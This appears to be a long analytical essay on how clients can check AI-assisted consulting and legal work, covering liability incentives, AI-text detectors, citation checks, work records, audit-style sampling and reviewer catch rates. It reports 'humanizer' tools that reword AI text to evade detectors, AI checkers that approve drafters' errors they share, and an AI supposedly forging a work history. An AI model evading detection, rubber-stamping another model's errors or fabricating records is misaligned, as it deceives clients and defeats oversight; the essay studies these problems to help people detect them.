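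A broad AI exclusion in a firm's liability insurance could leave a client worse off than it expects. If a small consultancy with $100,000 in the bank loses a $2 million claim, and its insurer refuses to pay because an analyst used AI to draft one chapter, the client will recover very little. Clients of English solicitors have better protection because the regulator sets minimum terms for solicitors' compulsory insurance and restricts what insurers may exclude. Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance at all.

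### When skipping a check pays

Liability also matters to clients who never sue, because the threat of it might make firms check their work. Suppose that a check costs the firm *c*, and that being caught without one costs it *L*. If the chance of being caught is *p*, skipping the check costs the firm *p* × *L* on average. So the firm saves money by skipping the check whenever

*c* > *p* × *L*.

If the check costs $20,000 and the loss is $100,000, checking pays only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss:

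| Loss if caught | Chance of being caught above which a $20,000 check pays |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | None |
| $25,000 | 80% |
| $100,000 | 20% |
| $500,000 | 4% |
| $2 million | 1% |

A cap on liability puts a firm in a higher row of this table. If the firm's contract limits its liability to $15,000 and it has no reputation to worry about, the check isn't worthwhile for the firm, however likely an error is to be detected.

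A firm that skips the check is less likely to pay for an error than it may seem, because three things have to happen first. The report has to contain a serious error, somebody has to notice it, and the client has to make the firm pay. If those chances are 30%, 25% and 50%, the firm has a 3.75% chance of paying. With a loss of $100,000, skipping the check saves the firm $20,000 and costs it an average of $3,750. The loss would have to exceed about $533,000 before doing the check saved the firm money.

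The check is worth the money for the client. If a serious error costs the client $100,000, a 30% chance of one costs it $30,000 on average, which is more than the $20,000 check (assuming that the check finds every error). The firm's average loss is lower, at $3,750, only because some errors go unnoticed and clients don't win every claim.

With better AI, the check may not be worth its cost. If only 5% of unchecked reports contained a serious error, the client's average loss would be $5,000, and it would be better off without a $20,000 check, provided the firm lowered its price. A client should want the check when it is worth more than it costs. The problem is that the firm decides whether to check but bears little of the loss.

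Liability caps, limits on sanctions and the firm's own assets restrict how far courts can use large penalties to make up for a low chance of detection. Insurance also weakens the deterrent. If a policy pays everything above the first $10,000, the firm loses $10,000 plus any increase in its premiums. Excluding AI errors from coverage would restore the firm's reason to check its work, but might leave the client with nobody able to pay.

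Checking is much more worthwhile financially for court filings. Feldman's first brief cited 60 cases. Looking up each one might take three minutes, so checking them all would take three hours and cost $1,200 at $400 an hour. If the sanction is $5,000, checking saves money on average when the chance of being caught is above 24%. The chance of being caught citing 14 nonexistent cases is surely much higher than that when an opposing lawyer is looking for mistakes.

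Yet lawyers keep filing invented cases, so many of them must be skipping this calculation or using the wrong number in it. State Farm's outside counsel thought the tool had checked the citations, and the Pinsent Masons partner didn't know that anyone had used AI. Heavier penalties won't make people check for errors they don't believe are there, but they may push firms to train staff and ask where quotations came from.

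Checking a consulting report costs more, and often nobody is looking for errors. A client can do little about the firm's finances or its insurer, but it can make errors more likely to be caught by testing some of the work itself. The contract should mention these tests, because a test the firm didn't expect comes too late to affect whether it checked that report.

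## Evidence of expert work in the document and the work record

A client can test a report by examining the document, asking for the records behind it, or questioning the people who wrote it. Pasting the document into an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote it, is the quickest test but the least useful.

### How well detectors work

Companies that sell AI-text detectors mostly train a language model on many human and AI texts to tell them apart by their wording. Pangram, a leading product, splits a document into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines the estimates into a label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Some free tools instead measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI tends to choose more predictable words than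 people do.

Detectors rarely make mistakes on text that is entirely human or entirely AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors and general-purpose models on about 36,000 documents. The detector Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human-written documents as AI, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or its rival GPTZero on 400 texts.

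AI detectors do much worse on text that mixes human and AI work. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model polish the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers then ran the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords AI text to evade detection, and the detectors flagged at most about 4%. So an honest author who asks AI to tidy a paragraph is more likely to be accused than someone who disguises a draft written entirely by AI.

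The detectors also flagged some recent abstracts that the researchers hadn't altered. Pangram flagged 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more, but abstracts with long academic words also tended to score higher, and a legal brief probably reads more like a theology abstract than a chemistry one.

Clients should be especially careful with labels such as "mixed" from AI detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were very rare, but they became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as AI use.

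### What a perfect detector would flag

A government department might receive 100 reports a year. If the consultants used AI on 80 of them and properly checked 72 of those, the department would worry about the other 8.

Suppose a department receives 100 consultants' reports, of which 80 are AI-assisted and 8 of those 80 went unchecked. A perfect AI detector would flag all 80. Only 10% of the flagged reports would be unchecked, compared with 8% of all reports, so the department would learn almost nothing from the flags. If it rejected every flagged report, it would lose 72 good ones to avoid 8 bad ones. And if the careless consultants disguised their AI text with a humanizer while the careful ones didn't, the detector would flag the 72 good reports and miss nearly all the bad ones.

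Newer tools come somewhat closer to what the department wants to know. Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a person or an AI had come up with a document's ideas, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered correctly about 97% of the time on a sample of 860 documents. But the source of an idea doesn't show whether an expert evaluated it. A lawyer who asks AI for five arguments, tests them all and keeps two has used expert judgment, even though the ideas came from AI. A consultant's bad idea would be classified as human even if he never checked a fact. The sample also consisted of writing such as essays, news and fiction, not advice to clients.

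The department would do better to look for signs that nobody checked the work. If, for example, 6 of the 8 unchecked reports and 2 of the other 92 cite a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the report's claim, looking up the sources would flag 8 reports, 6 of them (75%) unchecked. It would also catch reports that a detector misses. GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that only about half of the conference papers in which the company found invented citations seemed to be largely AI-written.

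### Three levels of citation check

A client can check a citation at three levels:

1. The source exists.
2. The source says what the document claims it says.
3. What the source says supports the document's conclusion.

Checking that a source exists takes a few minutes, and software can do it in bulk. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the company's tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms, because it flags any source it can't find online. Passing this check is weaker evidence of expert work than it used to be, because an AI system that can search the web will cite mostly real sources whether or not anyone reads them.

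Someone has to open a source to find out whether it says what the document claims. In *An v. Archblock* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), a man representing himself used AI to draft a motion. He cited a real case for a point about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but the case had nothing to do with discovery. He also quoted a sentence that the judge couldn't find in any case.

Will faced a harder version of the problem in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. In January 2026 the defendants' lawyers pointed out invented quotations and misstated law in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted the next day that he had used AI to revise the brief, and filed a corrected version. He had deleted the quotation marks but kept the sentences' claims about the cases.

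The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people such as company directors, who must act in others' interests) nearly always have a financial stake aligned with the organizations they serve. Will (2026) pointed out in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that this idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about using company money for personal benefit. Rollo had assured the court that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

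Rollo's correction made the errors harder to find. Anyone can check a quotation in seconds by searching the court decision for it, but showing that a paraphrase is wrong requires reading the decision. A client who asks a firm to fix its citations should therefore ask for the passage that supports each one.

The $2,500 penalty mentioned earlier came in November. Brinsa reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. His clients won the fee dispute anyway, so a brief can reach the right result even with false support.

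The hardest thing to check is whether a source supports the conclusion. The hospital report might cite a real study in which merging two emergency departments shortened waiting times, and describe it accurately. But if those departments were a mile apart and the hospital group's are 25 miles apart, the study is poor evidence for this merger. A client who doesn't know which differences matter could ask the firm for the best study against its recommendation, or pay a specialist to read the three or four most important sources.

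### The KPMG and PwC papers

GPTZero's investigation of an October 2025 KPMG paper is a good test of how far the levels agree. The paper, on how companies use AI agents to serve customers, had 45 citations. GPTZero judged that five were accurate, 28 pointed to a real source but got the title or other details wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace.

GPTZero then judged whether the sources supported KPMG's claims. Of the 33 sources it could trace, 12 fully supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the claim, while six of the 16 citations that GPTZero called hallucinations, usually because of a wrong title or author, led to sources that did. A client who only checked whether the sources existed would have trusted some claims that those sources did not fully support.

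KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, though the release doesn't mention AI. Another source mentioned agents, but they were human staff.

According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the Financial Times confirmed the errors in KPMG's paper, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG withdrew the paper. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool was used, but the system and the extent of its use remain unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

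GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* also examines four papers that PwC's Middle East firm published between 2024 and 2026. Only four citations across the papers met GPTZero's definition of a fake, but many real sources didn't support the claims attached to them. One paper promoted a PwC system called Citizen Pulse and claimed that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it, but none of the cited pages mentions it. Another put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China in 2024 at 13 million, while its source gives 3.58 million. PwC Middle East said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*.

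These were the firms' own publications, not work commissioned by clients. Firms may review paid work more carefully, or less carefully because fewer people will read it. GPTZero sells AI detection and citation checks, and promotes them at the end of each investigation. Readers can check whether a press release mentions AI, but GPTZero's conclusions about who wrote the text deserve more caution. One PwC link contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, but a person may still have read the linked page. TechSpot reports that GPTZero's Paul Esau conceded to the Financial Times that some suspicious road-accident figures in a PwC paper were chaotically sourced rather than fake.

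### What to request from the work record

The client needs the work record to see whether anybody weighed the alternatives, because even perfect citations don't show that. The work record is everything produced while preparing the deliverable.

Will's July order to Rollo is a good model for a client's request for records. She asked for a timeline of his AI use, the name of whoever entered the prompts, and an account of how the output got into the brief. She also asked what instructions the citation checkers had received, which tools they used, whether a lawyer had verified the cited text, and why the flawed statements had survived the correction. Rollo had to reconstruct all this months later. Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* reports that another law firm then asked to submit facts about what it called inconsistencies in his firm's defense. A client can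 avoid such arguments by asking for the records before work starts.

| Record | What it shows | Cost of faking it with AI | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list with page references | Somebody may have found the passage | Almost nothing | Open some of the pages |
| Calculation files | How the figures follow from the data | Low, but the formulas must reproduce the report's figures | Change an input and see what happens |
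| Draft history | Who changed what, and when | Low for loose files, higher in a system that logs edits | View it in the original system |
| Rejected alternatives | Which options somebody considered | Almost nothing | Ask the person who rejected them |
| Named reviewers | Whom to question | Nothing | Call them |

Page references are easy to invent, as Deloitte's footnote to a nonexistent book showed, but they are useful because clients can check them quickly. Langham (2026) describes a law firm that went further after AI errors in a court filing and began requiring a PDF of the court opinion behind every quotation.

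Signatures and lists of reviewers are weak evidence on their own that anyone checked the work. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had all broken the rules by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented legal authority.

The draft history is the best evidence of judgment, especially where a person overruled the AI and gave a reason. For example, if Dr. Wells raised a hospital report's risk rating because the AI's draft ignored winter demand, the history should show the old rating, the new one and the date of the change.

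An AI system could forge such a history in minutes, including crossed-out options and worried margin notes. But forging it would be fraud, as would faking a detailed disclosure, so the main danger is a firm determined to lie rather than a careless one. To guard against deliberate deception, a client needs records that the firm can't rewrite, such as drafts the client received by email during the work.

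Prompts are also worth keeping because they can show whether the conclusion came before the reasons. Van Ness Feldman describes a lawsuit involving the video game company Krafton, whose chief executive had followed much of a ChatGPT-generated plan and then removed the founders of a studio the company owned. He later admitted deleting the chat logs, but the strategy document survived, and the Delaware court quoted it at length as evidence that Krafton had manufactured its justifications after the fact. Similarly, a prompt asking for reasons to support a merger, dated before anyone studied the merger, would suggest that the conclusion came first.

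### Limits on sharing records

A firm can have good reasons to withhold part of the record. A consultant's files may include another client's data, or remarks from a nurse who was promised anonymity. The firm can remove names, show the files on a screen without handing over copies, or let a neutral reader inspect them, much as regulators rather than shareholders inspect an auditor's working papers.

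Legal work has a further complication, attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep confidential discussions with their lawyers from an opponent. The privilege belongs to the client, who can read its own lawyer's drafts without losing it but may lose it by passing them to an outsider, such as a business partner. American states also differ on whether clients can demand a lawyer's internal notes. A consultant's records are usually not privileged, so a client that collects them may one day have to give them to an opponent. AI-assisted legal advice raises similar problems, which *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) addresses for company directors.

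Clients can also leak information when they check the work. Pasting a legal opinion into a public detector or chatbot hands it to another company. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department attorney who breached department policy by uploading confidential files, including two documents under a court's protective order, to a public AI platform.

### Questioning the expert

For each important judgment, clients can ask the expert why they made a particular assumption, what would change their conclusion, and which option they rejected and why.

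The hospital group might ask why the consultants forecast demand from five years of data when ten were available. Someone reciting the report could answer that five years balances recent trends against a large enough sample. Someone who had thought about the choice might explain that a walk-in clinic opened nearby six years ago and took a fifth of the minor injuries, so the older figures would overstate demand. The hospital group doesn't need statistics to prefer the second answer, because it knows when the clinic opened. It can then ask how the forecast would change if the clinic closed.

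Asking professionals whether they checked their work is much less useful than asking about its content, which is harder to bluff about. Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025) reports that the man in that case admitted using AI when Will questioned him but wrongly insisted that he had confirmed every citation. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes another case, in which lawyers first denied using unchecked AI and later conceded it. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who blamed a draft filed by mistake. If someone with the case open in front of them had asked Rollo what *Perconti* decided, he would have had to know.

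Expert witnesses routinely face questions like these. In English civil cases, an expert whose field is divided must summarize the range of opinion in the report and give reasons for their own view. Lawyers then test the opinion in cross-examination by changing an assumption and asking whether the conclusion still holds. Courts have long relied on such questions, but that doesn't prove they work. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether they distinguish professionals who reasoned about a report from those who only read it.

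Research on oral examinations gives clients reason to be cautious about judging expertise from a conversation. The American Board of Internal Medicine dropped its oral examination in 1972, largely because the results were unreliable. Medical schools have since moved toward many short tests with different examiners, since a student's performance on one case is a poor guide to the next. A client should likewise ask about several judgments, and have two people note their impressions separately before comparing them, to reduce the risk of simply rewarding the best talker.

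Good answers also don't show that the thinking came before the report was finished, and on a video call an AI system can supply answers as the client asks questions. Meeting in person prevents most live prompting, and comparing the answers with the draft history helps show when the thinking happened. If Wells explains that winter demand changed his mind, the hospital group can look for the draft where his conclusion changed. It should also make sure that Wells attends the meeting, since a partner who wasn't involved may answer badly even if the work is excellent.

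Questioning misses some faults. In the Minnesota case, the expert whose AI-drafted report misinformed the court was a Stanford professor writing about his own field. He could surely have discussed it for hours, but the opposing lawyers found the problem by looking up a citation. The hospital group could question Wells about all 10 judgments, at five minutes each, in under an hour, but it would still not know whether the 200 factual claims were true.

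## Checking a sample of the work

A hospital group that won't spend 33 hours checking all 200 factual claims in its report can check a sample and infer the quality of the rest. Auditors have long worked this way because they can't inspect every invoice, and their rules suit a consulting report fairly well.

### The chance of finding one fault

One invented study is reason enough to send a report back, so the client mainly wants to know how likely a sample is to reveal at least one fault. That probability depends on the share of claims that are wrong (the fault rate, *p*), the probability that a reviewer who checks a faulty claim notices the fault (the catch rate, *s*), and the number of claims the reviewer checks (*n*).

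1. A claim picked at random is faulty with probability *p*, and the reviewer notices with probability *s*, so each check finds a fault with probability *p* × *s*.
2. Each check therefore finds nothing with probability 1 − *ps*.
3. All *n* checks find nothing with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.
4. The chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

Suppose 10 of the hospital report's 200 claims are wrong, so *p* is 5%, and the reviewer never misses a fault. The probability that 20 random checks find at least one wrong claim is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

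The true figure is slightly higher because the formula allows for the reviewer picking the same claim twice. In practice she checks each claim only once, so every sound claim she checks leaves a higher share of faulty ones among the rest. The exact chance that all 20 claims are sound is 190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181, or 34%, so she has a 66% chance of finding a fault. To raise that to 95%, she would need to check 59 claims according to the formula, but 51 by the exact calculation.

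This correction matters once the sample exceeds about a tenth of the document. In a report with 2,000 claims and 100 faults, a 95% chance of finding at least one fault takes 58 checks, almost the same as the formula's 59. A report ten times as long needs hardly any more checking if the fault rate is the same. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, notes that the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small.

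The standard also has an example that matches the formula. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% error rate and finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate being higher is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, 60 checks would find at least one error 95.4% of the time.

If a reviewer catches only 70% of the errors in the claims they check, *ps* falls to 3.5%, and reaching 95% takes 85 checks by the formula, or 73 by the exact calculation for a 200-claim report. The table shows exact figures for the hospital report, assuming each check takes ten minutes.

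| Claims checked | Time | Chance of finding a fault, if the reviewer catches all | If the reviewer catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 66% | 52% |
| 51 | 8 hours 30 minutes | 95% | 86% |
| 73 | 12 hours 10 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 85 | 14 hours 10 minutes | 99.7% | 97% |

### Choosing which claims to check

Faults tend to cluster. If all ten faults are in one 20-claim appendix, three random checks there have a 10.5% chance of finding no fault (10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18), and so an 89% chance of finding at least one. Three random checks across the whole report would have only a 14% chance of finding one.

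The client has to guess where the faults are, and if the appendix has none, those three checks find nothing. Auditors deal with this by stratifying, which means sorting similar items into sets and sampling each set separately. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard, states that results from one set apply only to that set, so the hospital group could confirm every travel time and still know nothing about the cited studies.

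Consequences matter as well as risk. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item for which they aren't willing to accept any sampling risk. The hospital group could divide its 51 checks like this:

| Group | Claims | Checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the recommendation depends on, such as travel times | 12 | 12 | One error could reverse the advice |
| Claims from the AI's literature search | 48 | 20 | The AI may have invented or distorted studies |
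| Summaries of interviews | 60 | 12 | Only the firm's notes can confirm them |
| Everything else | 80 | 7 | The guess about risk may be wrong |

Assuming the reviewer catches every fault in the claims they check, this plan has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one fault if eight of the ten are in the literature claims. If all ten are in "everything else", the chance is only 62%, compared with 95% for 51 random checks. That lower chance is a reasonable tradeoff for checking all 12 critical claims.

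The contract should say that the client will check a sample, but the client should choose the claims after delivery. A firm that knew which 51 claims the client would check could verify those and leave the other 149 unchecked. The hospital group can number the claims in each group and use a spreadsheet to pick some at random. Choosing by eye is worse because people are drawn to surprising claims and skip dull tables, which the firm may not have checked either.

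If the firm can't produce a source for a sampled claim, the client should count the claim as faulty. The FRC standard similarly requires auditors to treat an item they can't test as an error.

### When a fault turns up

If one claim in a random sample of 20 is wrong, the best estimate is that 5% of all the claims are wrong, or 10 in a report with 200 claims. That estimate is rough, but it is better than assuming the reviewer found the only error. Correcting that claim and accepting the rest is therefore the wrong response, although firms will probably offer it.

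Firms may also call a fault found in the sample a one-off. According to the FRC, British auditors may treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work that makes them highly certain the rest is unaffected. The client can ask the firm for equally strong evidence.

The cause of the fault determines what to check next. If the wrong claim came from the AI's literature search, the client should have every claim from that search checked, since the British standard suggests extending tests to all items that share a feature with the errors. A mistyped date may need only a correction. An invented interview quotation is much more serious because it raises doubts about all the interviews and the people who wrote them up. The PCAOB makes a similar distinction between error and fraud.

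The firm should then do the remaining checks itself, at its own expense, and return a corrected report with a list of changes. The client should test a new random sample from that version, because the firm will have fixed the claims in the old sample.

### What a clean sample shows

A report can contain many faults even if a sample of its claims has none. If a perfect reviewer checks 20 of a report's 200 claims and finds no faults, the client can be 95% confident that the report has fewer than 27. If the reviewer checks 51 and finds none, the client can be equally confident that it has fewer than 10. Ruling out two or more faults with the same confidence would take 155 clean checks. Sampling can expose careless work with modest effort, but showing that work is nearly perfect requires checking most of it.

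A sample can still help the client judge how careful the firm is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the client thinks the firm is equally likely to be careful, leaving 2 faults in the report, or careless, leaving 10. Finding no faults in a sample of 20 lowers the probability that the firm is careless from 50% to 30%, and finding none in a sample of 51 lowers it to 8%. Finding at least one fault in the sample of 20 raises it from 50% to 78%. A careful firm's report would also show a fault in that sample 19% of the time, so one fault is a good reason to keep looking but doesn't prove that nobody checked the report.

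A client would need a long record of clean work before it made sense to stop checking a firm or an AI tool. In an example from Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an error takes ten hours to sort out later and five minutes on average to find, so checking saves time unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To show that the rate is that low, a client would have to check 352 drafts in a row on the same kind of task and find no errors, and few clients buy that many similar reports from anyone.

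### How often reviewers notice faults

These calculations all depend on the catch rate, which may be much lower than 70%.

Reviewers may be especially likely to miss errors when they see an AI's answer before forming their own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had added errors to the recommendations for three cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 85% among doctors whose advice had no added errors and 73% among the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

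The doctors with flawed advice also chose the right main diagnosis less often, 76% of the time compared with 90.5% for the other group. Both averages include the three cases with good advice. If the first group matched the second on those three, it would have been right on only about 62% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

An older experiment with radiologists found a far larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. The simulated system erred far more often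 than a hospital would accept, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real tools.

If a client's reviewer caught only 20% of faults, they would need 299 checks under the formula, but the hospital report contains only 200 claims. Even after checking every claim, the reviewer would have an 11% chance of missing all ten faults.

A reviewer who believes that a draft is accurate will probably check it less carefully. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify. Lijo tested the effect of trust on an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was given the drafter's true error rate. When it was given a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong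 figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

The time spent on each claim also matters. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, the chance of spotting an existing fault rises quickly at first and then levels off. If finding a fault takes five minutes on average, a reviewer catches 45% of faults after three minutes on a claim, 70% after six minutes, and 95% after 15 minutes. The model isn't based on observations of people at work, but it suggests that a client who halves the time per claim should expect to need to check more claims.

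The records a reviewer can see can matter as much as the time they have. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that does scientific research, had it write a paper, and then planted errors in the paper that misrepresented the underlying results. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find the errors. Four had the paper and the computer code, and together they found one. The other four also had the system's full research log and an AI assistant to search it, and they found an average of 3.5 each. Eight people are too few to give a reliable catch rate, but the large gap suggests that an intelligent person with only a finished report and an hour to check it may find almost nothing.

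A client can measure what share of errors its reviewer catches. Before the review, a colleague changes ten claims in a copy of the report, for example by swapping two figures or citing a study for a finding it doesn't support. If the reviewer finds six, the catch rate for such errors is around 60%.

The reviewer may also catch more errors if the report's answer is hidden from her. The colleague could give her the claim "the average ambulance journey to the merged department would take __ minutes", along with the source, and compare her figure with the report's afterwards. The medical experiments suggest this would help, although they didn't test it.

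### Whether a second AI can do the checking

AI checkers cost so little that a client could have one check every claim. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

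Pooling models' answers by majority vote works less well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

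In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and so overrated weaker models.

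A second AI is less useful as a checker than its accuracy suggests. Suppose it works from memory, is wrong about 10% of all claims, and picks at random among three possible wrong answers. It would then repeat, and so approve, only about 3% of the drafting model's mistakes. But the claims that the drafter got wrong are likely to be hard ones. If the checker is wrong about half of them, and gives the same wrong answer as the drafter on 60% of the ones it gets wrong, it approves 30% of the mistakes.

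Shared errors matter less when the checker looks things up. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from old legal briefs and gave AI systems access to a free database of court decisions. The system that found the most errors, built on GPT-5, caught 84% of the faulty passages, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were faulty. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, caught 63%, and 76% of the passages it flagged were faulty. The newer versions of both models may do better.

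GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because the free database often lacks page numbers. The database also lacks some genuine decisions. When a model couldn't find a correct citation there, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged it 66% of the time and GPT-5 flagged it 25% of the time. A client whose AI checker can't read subscription journals can expect similar false alarms.

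About a quarter of the citations in this test were faulty, compared with 5% of claims in the hospital report. If the two systems performed roughly as they did in the test, Claude Code would flag about 6 of the report's 10 faulty claims and 12 of the sound ones, and GPT-5 would flag about 8 faulty claims and 76 sound ones. A person could check the 18 claims Claude Code flagged in three hours and would very probably find a faulty one. Checking 20 claims chosen at random would take longer and have a 66% chance of finding one.

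AI is therefore more useful for choosing which claims a person should check than for approving the report. The client should follow up every flag, even if only one of several models raised it, and also check some unflagged claims at random, because the models miss some of the same errors. Following up every flag can be a lot of work. The 11 systems and settings in Litvak's test produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, presumably with much repetition. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were wrong.

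AI checkers also need the work record. Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims from a research report and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They scored it from 0 to 1, with a high score only if it found most of the false claims and raised few false alarms. It scored 0.97 with the research log but 0.27 with only the report, which is worse than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims. Giving a chatbot only the finished report and asking whether it is accurate is therefore a poor test, at least for results that only the firm's files can confirm.

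### Omissions

Checking claims can't reveal what a report leaves out. The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions. In one paper, he deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that there might be unreported measures.

*From Process to Evidence* argues that a lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work, and that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document because it is a single piece of writing, not a sample. The second point is too strong for factual claims. Once the client has listed the 200 claims in the hospital report, checking a random sample of them supports conclusions about the rest, as it would with a year's invoices. It doesn't support conclusions about the firm's next report or about facts missing from the list.

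Auditors can find some omissions by sampling from a source other than the accounts. According to the PCAOB standard, an auditor can't find missing sales by testing the recorded ones, but can pick shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. The hospital group could likewise pick 10 of the 40 interviews at random and check whether their main points appear in the report. If only one nurse mentioned that the ambulance station is due to close, the sample would have a 25% chance of including her interview. If three interviewees mentioned it, the chance of including at least one of them would be 59%.

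Checking a sample works only for sources that the client can list. To find studies that the AI's search missed, someone has to run another search, preferably without looking at the first one.

### A second expert for the judgments

Sampling doesn't suit the report's ten judgments, because they aren't alike. A client who finds nine of them sound still knows little about the tenth, which may depend on different evidence and a different kind of expertise.

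The client can instead ask a second expert to answer the same questions without seeing the report. The hospital group, for example, could hire another former head of an emergency department and give her the data and interview notes. It would ask her neutral questions, such as "Is the risk to patients low, moderate or high?" rather than "Do you agree that it is moderate?" For each question, she would write down her answer, her main reason and what would change her mind. The hospital group would compare her answers with those of Dr. Wells, the expert who made the report's judgments, only after she had finished.

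The main reason to have the second expert assess the case before reading the report is that, in experiments on doctors and radiologists, experienced specialists made worse judgments after seeing a wrong suggestion. If she reads a confident, well-written report first, she may agree with it because of how it is written.

She should also answer without AI, or at least without the model that drafted the report. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean a perfect correlation. Errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Two experts who each consult a leading model may therefore give the client little more than one opinion.

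Some disagreement is normal, even between careful people who follow the same instructions. To build an answer key for their Los Angeles study, Worledge and colleagues had law students review 188 debt cases against written guidelines that lawyers and court staff had refined over several rounds. On the five requirements where any case failed, the students agreed between 88% and 97% of the time. Most cases passed, so the students would often have agreed by chance. On one requirement they agreed 92% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 84%. The researchers had a third student review each case and took the majority view.

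If two competent experts agreed on 88% of questions, they would agree on all ten only 28% of the time. They would probably agree less often on risk ratings and forecasts than on whether a document is in a file. One or two differences aren't evidence that Wells did poor work, but six would be hard to explain as ordinary disagreement. One disagreement can also cause several differences, since an expert who expects patient numbers to fall may answer four of the questions differently for that reason.

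The hospital group should use the differences to decide what to ask. If the second expert rates the risk to patients as high because of the winter ambulance figures, the group can ask Wells about those figures. If Wells and the second expert still disagree, the group knows the rating is open to dispute and can decide whether the merger makes sense under both ratings.

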